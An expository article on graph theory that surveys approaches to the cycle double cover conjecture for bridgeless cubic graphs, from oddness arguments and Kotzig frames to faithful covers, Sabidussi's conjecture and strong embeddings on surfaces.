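The simplest bridgeless cubic graphs of oddness 2 have a perfect matching M whose removal leaves exactly two cycles, A and B, both odd. One plan for double covering such a graph is to divide M into two parts, M₁ and M₂, and find, for each part, even subgraphs that together use the edges of that part twice and the edges of A and B once. The subgraphs for both parts then use every edge exactly twice. This plan follows Häggkvist and McGuinness (2005), in *Double covers of cubic graphs with oddness 4*.

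Each edge of M with both ends on A covers two vertices of A. Since A has an odd number of vertices, an odd number of edges of M must join A to B. A single such edge would be a bridge, so there are at least three. Let M₁ consist of three of them, and let M₂ contain all the other edges of M.

The three edges of M₁ divide each of A and B into three segments. Any two of these edges form a cycle with the segments of A and B that join them and avoid the third edge. The three cycles formed this way use each edge of M₁ twice and each edge of A and B once.

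The edges of M₂ have an even number of ends on each of A and B, because each cycle has an odd number of vertices and M₁ takes three of them. These ends divide each cycle into an even number of segments, which one can colour alternately red and blue. The edges of M₂ and the red segments form an even subgraph, and so do the edges of M₂ and the blue segments. Together, these two subgraphs cover each edge of M₂ twice and each edge of A and B once, which brings the total to five even subgraphs.

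In the Petersen graph, one can put the spokes at 0, 1 and 2 into M₁ and the spokes at 3 and 4 into M₂. The first three cycles below come from M₁ and the last two from M₂:

- 0, 1, 1′, 3′, 0′
- 1, 2, 2′, 4′, 1′
- 2, 3, 4, 0, 0′, 2′
- 3, 4, 4′, 1′, 3′
- 4, 0, 1, 2, 3, 3′, 0′, 2′, 4′

Their lengths are 5, 5, 6, 5 and 9, which add up to 30 as they should.

The division of M matters. If all five spokes were in M₁, the cycles would have to use each spoke twice and each edge of the pentagon and the star once. King, Huynh and Oum's counterexample to Souza's theorem shows that no such list of cycles exists.

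If removing M also leaves some even cycles, three paths from A to B take the place of the three edges. Shrinking every remaining cycle to a vertex gives a graph in which any edge cut separating A from B has an odd number of edges. The cut cannot be a single edge, so it has at least three, and by Menger's theorem there are three edge-disjoint paths from A to B. Where several of these paths pass through the same even cycle, their continuations may have to be swapped before the cycle's segments can be divided up. The rest of the argument is the same.

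### Four odd cycles, and graphs with many more

When the 2-factor has four odd cycles, M₁ must have an odd number of ends on each of them and an even number on every other cycle, and M₁ and the 2-factor must together form a bridgeless graph. Three paths between two cycles are no longer enough, and some choices of M₁ fail in the same way as the five spokes.

A three-edge-colouring can show that a choice is good. Take the graph formed by M₁ and the 2-factor, and smooth out the vertices where only two edges meet. Suppose the result has a three-edge-colouring, and let D be any even subgraph of it, such as the 2-factor. Each edge lies in two of the three unions of two colours. Take the symmetric difference of D with each union. An edge outside D still lies in two of the resulting even subgraphs, while an edge of D now lies only in the one whose original union did not contain it. The three even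 subgraphs therefore cover each edge of D once and every other edge twice, as the plan requires.

Adding D gives a 4-cycle double cover that contains D. Every cycle in a three-edge-colourable graph therefore belongs to some double cover, as Goddyn's stronger conjecture requires. Hoffmann-Ostenhof, Zhang and Zhang (2019) credit this lemma to Goddyn and to Zhang, in a form that also applies to non-cubic graphs.

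Häggkvist and McGuinness proved that a graph of oddness 4 always has a suitable M₁, unless three edges separate it into two sides that each contain a cycle. A smallest counterexample cannot have such a cut, so every bridgeless cubic graph of oddness 4 has a double cover. The colouring test fails for graphs made from the Petersen graph by replacing its vertices with three-edge-colourable pieces, so they also had to handle these graphs in their proof. Huck had independently proved the result with five even subgraphs, in an argument that Häggkvist and McGuinness call long and complicated. By the time of Zhang's 2012 monograph, mathematicians knew that a smallest counterexample must have oddness at least 6 and no Hamilton path.

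Proofs for oddness 6, then 8 and so on could never have covered all snarks, because oddness has no upper limit. To see this, take any bridgeless cubic graph with n vertices and replace each vertex with a copy of the Petersen graph from which one vertex is missing. Each copy has nine vertices and three loose ends, which take the place of the three edges at the old vertex. Now consider any 2-factor of the new graph. Its cycles enter and leave a copy equally often, so they use either none or two of its loose ends:

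- If they use none, separate cycles cover the nine vertices of the copy, so at least one of them is odd.
- If they use two, putting back the missing vertex turns the part inside the copy into a 2-factor of the Petersen graph. The Petersen graph has no cycle shorter than five and none through all ten vertices, so this 2-factor consists of two cycles of length five. One of them avoids the missing vertex and lies entirely inside the copy.

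Every copy contains an odd cycle either way, so the new graph has oddness at least n.

These graphs have three-edge cuts that separate two cycles, so they could not be smallest counterexamples. Later authors studied large oddness in snarks without such cuts. The papers that cite *Double covers of cubic graphs with oddness 4* include *Small snarks with large oddness* and one whose title gives 44 as the smallest number of vertices for a snark with oddness 4 and cyclic connectivity 4. Cyclic connectivity 4 means that at least four edges must be removed to separate two cycles.

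Large oddness and large girth are different obstacles. Karabáš and colleagues constructed snarks of large girth that have oddness 2. Huck and Kochol's theorem shows that these snarks have cycle double covers, even though they contain none of the short cycles that the search for reducible pieces relied on.

### Spanning subgraphs with a special colouring

A snark may still contain a large three-edge-colourable graph. A *Kotzig graph* has a three-edge-colouring in which any two colours together form a single cycle through all the vertices. K4 is an example. Ye and Zhang (2011), in *Cycle Double Covers and Semi-Kotzig Frame*, credit Goddyn, and also Roland Häggkvist and Klas Markström, with the theorem that a cubic graph has a 6-cycle double cover if some subgraph containing all its vertices becomes a Kotzig graph when the subgraph's degree-two vertices are smoothed out.

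In the proof, each edge of the Kotzig graph corresponds to a path in G, and every edge of G outside the subgraph joins two smoothed-out vertices on these paths. If one end lies on a red path and the other on a blue path, both ends lie on the red-blue cycle. If both ends lie on red paths, they lie on both the red-blue and green-red cycles, and either can be chosen. Every extra edge therefore becomes a chord of one of the three two-coloured cycles. The chords assigned to a cycle have an even number of ends on it, so the segments between the ends can alternate between two even subgraphs, as before. Together, these two subgraphs use each chord twice and each edge of the cycle once. The three cycles together use every edge of the subgraph twice, so the six even subgraphs form a double cover of G.

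An arbitrary three-edge-colouring would not be enough, because the red and blue edges together could form two separate cycles, with an extra edge joining one to the other. Each cycle might then contain an odd number of ends of extra edges, so its segments could not alternate.

Several later results allow the spanning subgraph to have more than one piece. In a *Kotzig frame*, every piece has an even number of vertices and is either a cycle or a Kotzig graph with extra vertices along its edges. Häggkvist and Markström showed in 2006 that a bridgeless cubic graph has a 6-cycle double cover if it has a Kotzig frame with at most one piece that is not a cycle. Ye and Zhang relaxed the condition on that piece by letting its blue and green edges form several cycles. Its red and blue edges must still form a single cycle through all its vertices, as must its red and green edges, and this must remain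 true after one swaps blue and green along any of the blue-green cycles. Fleischner, Häggkvist and Hoffmann-Ostenhof (2017), in *Cycle Double Covers via Kotzig Graphs*, allowed two pieces that are not cycles, or any number if edges of the graph link them in a suitable way.

Proving the full conjecture this way also requires showing that suitable frames exist. Häggkvist and Markström had conjectured that every 3-connected cubic graph contains a spanning Kotzig graph, but Hoffmann-Ostenhof found that some do not even have a Kotzig frame. Fleischner and colleagues knew of no such example among graphs where at least four edges must be removed to separate two cycles, and conjectured that none exists. Their conjecture, together with a second one about how to colour the edges between the pieces, would imply the cycle double cover conjecture.

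We could try to avoid the question of existence by asking only for a connected spanning subgraph that is three-edge-colourable after smoothing. Ye and Zhang show that such a subgraph always exists if separating two cycles requires removing at least four edges. They remove a perfect matching from the graph and shrink each remaining cycle to a vertex. Disconnecting the shrunken graph requires removing at least four edges, so by a theorem of Tutte and Nash-Williams it contains two edge-disjoint spanning trees. From one tree, they choose a set of edges with an odd number of ends on each odd cycle and an even number on each even cycle, and delete these edges from the original graph. Each cycle then keeps an even number of attached edges, so the remaining graph is three-edge-colourable after smoothing, and the other tree keeps it connected.

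A theorem that every such subgraph yields a 6-cycle double cover would therefore give one for every bridgeless cubic graph. Häggkvist and Markström had conjectured this theorem, and by Ye and Zhang's argument it is no easier to prove than the general problem with six even subgraphs. The proof relies mainly on the single cycles in a Kotzig graph.

### Graphs with few cuts of three edges

The three unions also give a double cover for some graphs that are not cubic. Suppose that one can divide the edges of a graph into three classes so that, at every vertex, the number of edges in each class has the same parity as the vertex's degree. The union of any two classes then has an even number of edges at every vertex, so the three unions form a double cover. In a cubic graph, such a division is a three-edge-colouring.

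Jaeger proved in 1979 that this division exists for every bridgeless graph with no cut of three edges. Catlin showed in *Double cycle covers and the Petersen graph, III* that a bridgeless graph with at most 13 such cuts either has this division or can be turned into the Petersen graph by contracting some of its edges, but not both.

Catlin's note repairs a lemma from an earlier proof. The lemma states that every vertex of a smallest counterexample to this theorem has odd degree. If some vertex had even degree, one could replace two of its edges with a single edge joining their other ends, without reducing the number of edges needed to separate any two other vertices. The resulting graph is smaller, so it satisfies the theorem. If it has a division into three classes, so does the original graph. If it contracts to the Petersen graph, the original graph contracts either to the Petersen graph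 or to a graph with a cycle of length less than five. Both cases contradict what is known about a smallest counterexample.

The theorem helps little with the cycle double cover conjecture, because the hard case is cubic graphs. The three edges at each vertex of a cubic graph form a cut, so a cubic graph with more than 13 vertices has too many three-edge cuts for the theorem to apply. Any counterexample had to have far more vertices than that.

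### From colours to pairs of labels

In the 2026 proof, OpenAI points out that a three-edge-colouring amounts to a choice of two labels for every edge. With the labels 0, p and q, red edges get {0, p}, blue edges get {0, q} and green edges get {p, q}. Each label occurs twice at every vertex, and the edges that carry a given label form one of the three unions of two colour classes. The proof labels each edge with a pair of three-bit vectors, under a looser rule that allows some of the eight vectors to be absent at a vertex.

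Hušek and Šámal applied the same method with the four two-bit vectors 00, 01, 10 and 11 as labels. Let the colours be 01, 10 and 11. Exactly one label is missing at each vertex. For a given colouring, the double covers correspond to the ways of choosing a missing label for each vertex so that the missing labels at the two ends of an edge are either equal or differ by the colour of that edge. All vertices can miss the same label, which gives the three unions of two colour classes. Hušek and Šámal count the other choices and conclude that a connected, bridgeless, three-edge-colourable cubic graph with n vertices has at least 2^(n/2−1) double covers. For K4 this bound is two. If its four vertices all miss the same label, the cover consists of the three cycles of length four, and if they miss four different labels, it consists of the four triangles.

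Four labels are never enough for a snark, by Jaeger's equivalence. With eight, the proof can start from Kilpatrick and Jaeger's theorem instead of a colouring, but a solution is no longer obvious. The construction does not use perfect matchings, odd cycles or Kotzig frames, so it works the same way for snarks of any oddness. But it gives up to eight even subgraphs, so the older theorems remain stronger for the graphs they cover. Huck and Kochol's theorem gives five for graphs of oddness 2, and a spanning Kotzig graph gives six.

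## Covers with prescribed multiplicities and forbidden turns

A stronger statement can be easier to prove by induction than a weaker one, because we can assume more about smaller graphs. Goddyn's conjecture was one attempt to use this. A more flexible approach starts from what remains after part of a double cover has been chosen. If we choose a cycle C as the first member, the remaining cycles must use each edge of C once and every other edge twice. This is no longer a double cover problem, so an induction hypothesis about double covers does not apply. Seymour's 1979 paper, *Sums of circuits*, dealt with a larger class of problems, in which removing a cycle always leaves another problem of the same class.

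### Weights and cuts

Each edge e has a *weight* p(e), which is a nonnegative integer. A *faithful cover* is a list of cycles in which each edge e occurs exactly p(e) times. A double cover is a faithful cover for weight 2 on every edge. Removing a cycle from a faithful cover leaves a faithful cover for the weights obtained by subtracting 1 from the weight of each edge of that cycle.

Some weights have no faithful cover. A *cut* consists of all the edges between some set of vertices and the rest of the graph. A cycle that crosses a cut has to come back, so it crosses an even number of times. From this Seymour obtained two necessary conditions:

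- The total weight of every cut is even, because every cycle contributes an even number to it.
- No edge has more than half the total weight of a cut that contains it. Each of the p(e) cycles through e must return across the cut along some other edge, so the other edges have a total weight of at least p(e).

A weight that meets both conditions is *admissible*. If every edge has weight 2, the first condition always holds, and the second fails only for a cut with a single edge, which is a bridge. So the cycle double cover conjecture is the claim that the constant weight 2 has a faithful cover whenever it is admissible.

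Each condition alone is sufficient for an easier problem, as Matt DeVos explains in the Open Problem Garden, an online collection of unsolved problems (mdevos, 2007). The first is sufficient in 3-edge-connected graphs if one may subtract cycles as well as add them. Seymour proved that the second is sufficient if one may use fractions of cycles, such as half of one cycle and a third of another. A faithful cover allows neither subtraction nor fractions, and the two conditions together do not guarantee one.

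### A weight on the Petersen graph

The Petersen graph has an admissible weighting in which the five spokes have weight 2 and the edges of the outer pentagon and inner star have weight 1. The edges of weight 1 form two cycles, so every cut contains an even number of them and has even total weight. Every cut also has at least three edges, so if a cut contains an edge of weight 2, its other edges have total weight at least 2.

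The weight has no faithful cover. If it had one, adding the pentagon and the star to it would give a double cover containing both, which King, Huynh and Oum's counterexample to Souza's theorem rules out. Every cycle in a faithful cover would have length eight, but the weights add up to 20, which is not a multiple of eight.

Doubling all the weights removes the difficulty. The spokes then have weight 4 and the other edges weight 2, for a total of 40. One cycle of length eight is

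1, 2, 2′, 4′, 4, 3, 3′, 1′.

It uses every spoke except the one at 0. Rotating it gives five such cycles, each missing a different spoke. Together they use every spoke four times and every other edge twice. The original weight is therefore half the sum of these five cycles.

Seymour conjectured that every admissible weight whose values are all even has a faithful cover. The cycle double cover conjecture is the case in which all the values are 2. The 2026 proof settles that case, and repeating a double cover settles every other constant even weight, including 4 and 6, which earlier theorems had already settled. DeVos, Johnson and Seymour had found faithful covers for admissible weights, even or odd, whose values are all large and close enough together. These results do not settle Seymour's conjecture for even weights that vary freely from edge to edge.

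### Graphs without a subdivided Petersen graph

*Subdividing* a graph means replacing some of its edges with longer paths. Alspach, Goddyn and Zhang (1994), in *Graphs with the circuit cover property*, proved that the Petersen graph is the only obstacle, in the following sense:

> Every admissible weight on a graph has a faithful cover if and only if the graph contains no subdivided Petersen graph.

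One direction is easy. If a graph contains a subdivided Petersen graph, we can put the weights 1 and 2 from above on its paths and weight 0 on all other edges. The resulting weighting is admissible but has no faithful cover.

Alspach and Zhang had proved the other direction for cubic graphs, published in 1993. Zhang recalls that they announced the result for double covers in 1986. For weights 1 and 2 on a cubic graph, one can prove it by showing that a smallest counterexample has to look very much like the Petersen graph.

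Among cubic graphs that contain no subdivided Petersen graph and have an admissible weight, with values 1 and 2, but no faithful cover, let G be one with the smallest total weight. G has no cuts of two edges, since we could contract an edge as in the reduction to cubic graphs. G also has no three-edge-colouring, because the edges of weight 1 form an even subgraph and, as we have seen, a colouring would then give three even subgraphs that together use those edges once and all other edges twice, which is a faithful cover.

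Let e be any edge of weight 2, with ends x and y. Deleting e leaves an admissible weight with a smaller total, so the rest of the graph has a faithful cover. If a cycle in this cover passed through both x and y, we could put e back by splitting that cycle into two, as before, and G would have a faithful cover. So no cycle in the cover contains both x and y. The graph is still connected without e, so the cover contains a chain of cycles from x to y in which each cycle shares a vertex with the next. In a shortest such chain, only neighbouring cycles share vertices.

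This chain contains every cycle of the cover. Otherwise, the cycles of the chain, together with e at weight 2, would give an admissible weight with a smaller total than that of G. This weight would have a faithful cover, and adding the cycles outside the chain would give a faithful cover for G.

We colour the cycles of the chain alternately red and blue. Cycles of the same colour have no vertex in common. Every vertex other than x and y has three edges to cover, so exactly one red and one blue cycle pass through it. These two cycles share one of the three edges, which has weight 2, and the other two edges have weight 1. Only the first cycle passes through x and only the last through y, so x and y each have two edges of weight 1 in addition to e. The edges of weight 2 therefore form a perfect matching, and the edges of weight 1 form disjoint cycles that together pass through every vertex.

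Along each of these weight-1 cycles, the edges alternate between red and blue, except that the colour stays the same at x and at y. A weight-1 cycle is therefore odd exactly when it contains only one of x and y. Since G has no three-edge-colouring, at least one weight-1 cycle is odd, so x and y lie on two different odd cycles and any other cycles are even. The same argument applies to every edge of weight 2, so every edge of the matching joins these two odd cycles. Every vertex has a matching edge, so there are no other cycles. G therefore consists of two odd cycles of the same length, joined by a perfect matching.

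If two matching edges have adjacent ends on both odd cycles, G has a Hamilton cycle. To form it, remove the edge between those ends from each odd cycle and add the two matching edges. The Hamilton cycle is even, so G has a three-edge-colouring, which is a contradiction.

So no two matching edges are next to each other on both cycles. We number them 0, 1, 2 and so on around the first cycle, then read the numbers around the second cycle, starting from 0. No two consecutive numbers are adjacent after the 0, so by a standard fact about permutations, some four of the numbers there occur in the relative order 2-4-1-3 or 3-1-4-2. In both cases, these four edges and edge 0 connect the two cycles as the spokes of the Petersen graph connect its pentagon to its star, so G contains a subdivided Petersen graph after all.

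Alspach and colleagues extended the cubic case to all graphs and all admissible weights. The splitting lemma is of limited use for this extension because bypassing a vertex can create a subdivided Petersen graph in a graph that had none.

For double covers, the theorem proves the conjecture for every bridgeless graph that contains no subdivided Petersen graph, including all planar graphs. For planar graphs with weights 1 and 2, Seymour had already found faithful covers using the four colour theorem, and Fleischner had found them without it. The theorem turned out to add little for cubic graphs. Tutte had conjectured that every snark contains a subdivided Petersen graph, and Robertson, Seymour and Thomas later announced a proof, completed with other colleagues. By their result, the theorem does not apply to snarks, and the bridgeless cubic graphs to which it does apply all have three-edge-colourings,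 which give double covers directly.

### Forbidden turns

The false proof that doubles every edge fails because a cycle can go out along one copy of an edge and straight back along the other. Fleischner studied a problem in which one can forbid such turns. It starts with an *even graph*, which has an even number of edges at every vertex, and a division of the edges at each vertex into pairs. A *compatible cycle decomposition* splits the graph into cycles that share no edges and never use both edges of a pair.

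If the two copies of each edge in the doubled graph form a forbidden pair at both ends, no cycle in a compatible decomposition can consist of two copies of the same edge. Merging the copies then turns the decomposition into a cycle double cover of the original graph. Conversely, every cycle double cover gives a compatible decomposition of the doubled graph, so the cycle double cover conjecture is a special case of the problem with forbidden turns.

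Here too, a necessary condition is that no forbidden pair makes up more than half of a cut. In a doubled graph, this condition fails only if the original graph has a bridge. For even graphs in general, the condition is again not sufficient, and the standard counterexample is another form of the Petersen graph.

Contracting the five spokes of the Petersen graph merges i and i′ into a single vertex for each i. The ten remaining edges form K5, the graph with five vertices and an edge between every two of them. Two edges at each vertex come from the pentagon and two from the star. If each of these pairs is forbidden, a cycle that obeys the rule alternates between pentagon and star edges. Putting the spokes back makes the cycle cross a spoke at every vertex it visits, so a compatible decomposition of K5 would give a faithful cover of the Petersen graph with weight 2 on the spokes and 1 elsewhere.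 It is easier to see in K5 that no such cover exists. An alternating cycle has even length, which must be four in a graph with five vertices, and the ten edges cannot be divided into cycles of length four because ten is not a multiple of four.

According to an entry in the Open Problem Garden, Genghua Fan and Zhang improved on a theorem of Fleischner and András Frank by proving that the condition on cuts is sufficient for every even graph with no K5 *minor*, meaning that one cannot obtain K5 from the graph by deleting and contracting edges. For double covers, this adds nothing to the theorem of Alspach and colleagues, which already applies to these graphs because any graph that contains a subdivided Petersen graph has a K5 minor, as contracting the spokes shows.

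The entry also concerns a conjecture that a compatible decomposition always exists if disconnecting the graph takes at least six edges. This condition excludes K5 in a different way, since removing four edges can disconnect it. Doubling the edges of a 3-edge-connected graph gives a graph that meets the condition, so the conjecture would have implied the cycle double cover conjecture.

### Sabidussi's conjecture

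Gert Sabidussi studied forbidden turns that come from an *Euler tour*, a closed walk that uses every edge of a graph exactly once. Every connected even graph has such a tour. Sabidussi conjectured that if at least four edges meet at every vertex, then for any Euler tour, the graph's edges can be split into cycles so that no cycle contains two edges that are consecutive in the tour. The four-edge condition is needed because at a vertex with only two edges, the tour would forbid the only possible turn. The forbidden turns in K5 above do not come from an Euler tour, because following them leads around the pentagon or around the star but never from one to the other.

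Anton Kotzig proved the converse, which the Open Problem Garden also records. However such a graph is split into cycles, it has an Euler tour that never uses two edges of the same cycle in succession.

Ulyanov (2026), in *Graph Puzzles III.1*, proved Sabidussi's conjecture with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro and formalized the proof in Lean. The paper appeared on 14 July, four days after OpenAI announced its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture. It proves the stronger result that one can colour the edges with four colours so that consecutive edges of the tour always have different colours and every colour occurs an even number of times at every vertex. Each colour class is then an even subgraph, and splitting it into cycles gives the decomposition. Ulyanov finds the colouring by a counting argument based on the Chevalley–Warning theorem, which applies to systems of polynomial equations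 over a finite field, such as the integers modulo a prime p. If a system has more variables than the sum of its equations' degrees, the number of solutions is divisible by p.

The four colours give double covers of cubic graphs with a *dominating* cycle, a cycle C such that every edge of the graph has at least one end on C. An edge outside C either joins two vertices of C or joins a vertex of C to a vertex off C, whose three edges all end on C. Contracting all the edges outside C leaves an even graph in which every vertex has degree four or six, and C becomes an Euler tour of this graph.

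Colour this graph as in Ulyanov's theorem and undo the contractions. Every edge of C keeps its colour. Each edge outside C gets the colours of the two edges of C at an end on C, which are different because these edges are consecutive in the tour. If both ends lie on C, they give the same two colours, since every colour occurs an even number of times among the four edges at the contracted vertex. For the same reason, every colour occurs an even number of times at a vertex off C. The four colours therefore give four even subgraphs that use each edge of C once and every other edge twice. Together with C, they form a double cover by five even subgraphs. The 5-cycle double cover of the Petersen graph given earlier has this form, with the cycle of length nine as C.

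Fleischner, and independently Ash and Jackson, conjectured that a cubic graph has a dominating cycle whenever separating two of its cycles requires removing at least four edges. Together with Sabidussi's conjecture, this was for decades a possible route to the cycle double cover conjecture. The dominating cycle conjecture is still interesting now that double covers are known to exist, because with Ulyanov's theorem it would give every bridgeless graph a 5-cycle double cover, whereas the 2026 proof gives a double cover by eight even subgraphs.

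### Prescribing one cycle

After 1994, every graph for which the conjecture was still in doubt contained a subdivided Petersen graph, and so had admissible weights without a faithful cover. An induction that removed cycles and lowered weights had to avoid such weights. In the Petersen graph, the edges of weight 1 form two cycles, so one could hope that a faithful cover exists whenever they form only one. For cubic graphs, this is equivalent to Goddyn's conjecture. Adding a cycle C to a faithful cover for weight 1 on C and weight 2 elsewhere gives a double cover containing C, and removing C from such a double cover gives back the faithful cover.

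DeVos (2007), in *Bigger cycles in cubic graphs (Solved)*, describes an induction that keeps the edges of weight 1 together in one cycle, and thinks the idea is probably Seymour's. Suppose that the graph has another cycle C′ that passes through all the vertices of C. The symmetric difference C △ C′ is an even subgraph, so it splits into cycles. Put these cycles into the cover and lower the weights of their edges by 1:

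- An edge that lies only on C goes from weight 1 to 0, and we delete it.
- An edge that lies only on C′ goes from 2 to 1.
- An edge on both cycles keeps weight 1, and an edge on neither keeps weight 2.

The edges of weight 1 are now exactly the edges of C′. Smoothing out the vertices left with only two edges gives a smaller bridgeless cubic graph whose weight-1 edges form a single cycle, so the induction hypothesis applies.

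The induction needs a suitable C′ at every step. One exists if C is a Hamilton cycle, because by a theorem of Smith every edge of a cubic graph lies on an even number of Hamilton cycles, so there must be a second. One also exists if C misses exactly one vertex. Gluing two Petersen graphs at a vertex gives a graph with a cycle that misses two vertices and has no suitable C′. This example did not rule out the induction, because the graph has a three-edge cut with cycles on both sides, and a smallest counterexample has no such cut. Martin Kochol then constructed infinitely many graphs without such cuts that still have a cycle with no suitable C′, in *Stable dominating circuits in snarks* (2001). Jonas Hägglund later found smaller ones by computer, the smallest with 20 vertices.

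These examples show that the induction fails, but they do not contradict Goddyn's conjecture. Kochol's cycles are dominating, so Ulyanov's theorem now provides double covers that contain them.

In *Cycle covers*, Zhang studied the bad weights, using the term *contra pair* for a bridgeless cubic graph with a weight of 1s and 2s that meets the parity condition but has no faithful cover. A contra pair is minimal if deleting any edge of weight 2 leaves a graph with a faithful cover, and deleting the weight-1 edges of any cycle creates a bridge. The argument with the chain of cycles applies to every minimal contra pair, even one that contains a subdivided Petersen graph, so each consists of two odd cycles joined by a perfect matching of weight 2. The snarks that refuted Jackson's conjecture show that the Petersen graph is not the only bad case among highly connected graphs, because giving weight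 1 to the disjoint cycles in those counterexamples and weight 2 to all other edges leaves no faithful cover. This rules out an induction that treats the Petersen graph as the only exception among such graphs.

The 2026 proof does not use this line of work, though OpenAI lists the theorem of Alspach and colleagues among earlier partial results. After the reduction to cubic graphs, the proof uses no induction and removes no cycles, so weights other than 2 never arise.

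It also makes no progress on the prescribed-cycle problem, since its construction gives no way to choose one of the cycles in advance. Ulyanov's theorem solves the problem for dominating cycles of cubic graphs. For other cycles, Goddyn's conjecture appears to still be open.

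## Drawing the graph on a surface

The borders of the faces in a planar drawing form a double cover. This also works on any other surface, such as a torus (the surface of a ring), as long as the border of every face is a cycle. One can also try to build a surface from a double cover. This always succeeds for cubic graphs, so finding a double cover of a cubic graph is the same problem as drawing it on some surface so that every face is bordered by a cycle.

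### Gluing discs along the cycles

Given a graph with a double cover, we can glue a disc to the graph along each cycle in the cover, so that the disc's rim runs once around the cycle. A cycle listed twice gets two discs. For the four triangles of K4, the discs form the surface of a tetrahedron.

In a surface, every point has a neighbourhood that looks like a flat disc. Points inside the glued discs have one. A point in the middle of an edge also has one, because it lies on the rims of exactly two discs, which meet there like two half-discs along a common diameter. Only the vertices can lack such a neighbourhood.

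Each cycle through a vertex v uses two edges there, and its disc fills the *corner* between them. Every edge at v borders two corners, because two cycles use it. If we start in one corner and keep crossing edges into the next, we eventually return to the start, and the corners we visited form a closed fan. If this fan contains all the corners at v, they fit together into a disc. Otherwise the corners form several fans that touch only at v, and the surface is pinched there. Carmesin's *The cycle double cover theorem* calls a surface with finitely many such pinches a *pseudosurface* and gives the bowtie, two triangles that share a vertex, as an example. The bowtie's only cycle double cover uses each triangle twice. Two discs glued along the same triangle form a sphere, so the result is two spheres that touch at the shared vertex.

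Every double cover of the bowtie gives a pinched surface, but for other graphs only some double covers do. Suppose that four parallel edges a, b, c and d join u to v. The double cover that consists of the cycle ab twice and the cycle cd twice gives two spheres that touch at both u and v. The double cover ab, bc, cd, da gives a single sphere, on which the edges run from u to v like lines of longitude.

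### Strong embeddings

An *embedding* of a graph is a drawing of it on a surface in which no edges cross. It is *strong* if every face is a disc bounded by a cycle. The face boundaries of a strong embedding form a double cover, because each edge has two sides and no cycle uses an edge twice. A double cover of a connected graph comes from a strong embedding exactly when the corners at each vertex fit together into a single fan.

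Only a *2-connected* graph, one that stays connected when any single vertex is removed, can have a strong embedding. If removing v leaves several pieces, a cycle that went through v from one piece to another would have no way back. No corner at v then joins edges that lead to different pieces, so there are at least two fans. The *strong embedding conjecture* is that nothing else can go wrong:

> Every 2-connected graph has a strong embedding on some surface.

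In *Orientable embeddings and orientable cycle double covers of projective-planar graphs*, Ellingham and Zha (2009) credit this conjecture to Gary Haggard, who published on it in 1977. The conjecture implies the cycle double cover conjecture, because every bridgeless graph splits at single vertices into 2-connected pieces, and the face boundaries of all the pieces together form a double cover.

For cubic graphs the converse also holds, as Chan (2009) argues briefly in *A survey of the cycle double cover conjecture*. A 2-connected cubic graph has no bridge, since removing one end of a bridge would disconnect the graph. Suppose it has a double cover, and let a, b and c be the edges at some vertex. As in the reduction of triangles, each of the pairs ab, bc and ca lies in exactly one cycle of the cover. This gives three corners, any two of which share an edge, so they form a single fan. The same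 holds at every vertex, so the glued discs form a surface and are the faces of a strong embedding. Every double cover of a connected cubic graph therefore comes from a strong embedding.

With four edges at a vertex, the corners can form one fan of four or two fans of two, as the parallel edges show. Reducing the problem to cubic graphs does not remove this difficulty. Ellingham and Zha replace each vertex of degree d ≥ 4 with a cycle of length d, attaching one old edge to each vertex of the cycle. The enlarged graph is cubic, and contracting the new cycles turns its double cover into one of the original graph. But a face of the enlarged graph may touch a new cycle in two separate places. After the contraction, its boundary passes through the old vertex twice, and we have to split it into cycles. This changes which edges share a corner, so one fan can become several.

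### Why an arbitrary drawing is not enough

Every graph can be embedded on some surface by drawing it on a sphere and, wherever two edges cross, adding a handle that carries one edge over the other. Each edge has two sides, so the walks around the faces use every edge twice. These walks seem to give a cycle double cover, but the argument does not prove the conjecture. Like the argument that doubles every edge, it never uses the assumption that the graph has no bridges, which the conjecture needs.

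The argument fails because both sides of an edge may belong to the same face, so that the walk around this face uses the edge twice. On the sphere this happens only at a bridge, but on other surfaces it can happen at any edge.

For example, a graph with two vertices u and v joined by three parallel edges a, b and c can be drawn on a torus without crossings so that it has only one face. Gluing each side of a stretchy paper hexagon to the opposite side without twisting makes a torus. If the sides are labelled a, b, c, a, b, c in order, the six corners become two points, u and v, and the sides become the three edges between them. The only face is the inside of the hexagon, and the walk around it is a, b, c, a, b, c, which uses every edge twice. On a sphere, the same graph has three faces, bounded by the cycles ab, bc and ca.

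The graph K3,3 has two groups of three vertices and an edge between every two vertices from different groups. Mohar (2009), in *Strong embeddings of minimum genus*, shows that it has both strong and non-strong embeddings on the torus. Draw it as a hexagon 1-2-3-4-5-6 with the diagonals 14, 25 and 36. In the plane, we can draw 14 inside the hexagon and 25 outside it, but then 3 and 6 have no face in common. To add the edge 36, attach a handle that leads from the face 1-2-3-4 to the face 1-4-5-6 and run the edge along it. The handle merges the two faces into one, which now lies on both sides of the new edge. The walk around it is

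3, 4, 1, 2, 3, 6, 1, 4, 5, 6, 3,

and it uses both 36 and 14 twice. The same kind of walk blocked the induction that puts an edge back into a smaller graph. A better drawing on the torus has three faces, bounded by 1-2-3-4-5-6, 1-2-5-6-3-4 and 1-4-5-2-3-6. These cycles form a double cover.

A graph may have no strong embedding on the simplest surface where it can be drawn without crossings. The *genus* of a graph is the smallest number of handles one must add to a sphere to draw the graph without crossings. Seymour's 1979 paper records a conjecture, "probably due to Tutte", that every bridgeless cubic graph has a strong embedding on a surface of its own genus. Mohar traces a counterexample on the torus to Xuong's 1977 thesis, and shows that for every n, some cubic graph with 18n − 6 vertices fits on the torus but has no strong embedding on any orientable surface with fewer than n handles.

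Mohar's graphs consist of a planar graph and one extra edge xy, with 3n − 1 disjoint cycles nested around x that separate it from y. In a strong embedding, the boundary of a face that contains xy must cross all the nested cycles to return from y to x. Between any two consecutive cycles, this boundary contains an edge that bordered two faces in the planar drawing. The edge can now border only one other face, so at least one of the two planar faces is no longer a face. Taking the boundary of one such planar face from every third gap between the nested cycles gives n disjoint cycles. Mohar proves that cutting the surface along all n of these cycles leaves it connected, which requires at least n handles.

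### The Petersen graph on two surfaces

If all the faces of an embedding are discs, the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of faces depends only on the surface. This number, the *Euler characteristic*, is 2 for the sphere and 0 for the torus. Gluing discs to the six 5-cycles that cover the Petersen graph gives a surface with

10 − 15 + 6 = 1.

The only connected surface with this value is the *projective plane*, which is made from a sphere by treating each pair of opposite points as one point. The drawing comes from a dodecahedron, which has 20 vertices, 30 edges and 12 pentagonal faces. Merging opposite points leaves 10 vertices, 15 edges and 6 pentagons. K4 with its three cycles of length four also gives a projective plane, since 4 − 6 + 3 = 1.

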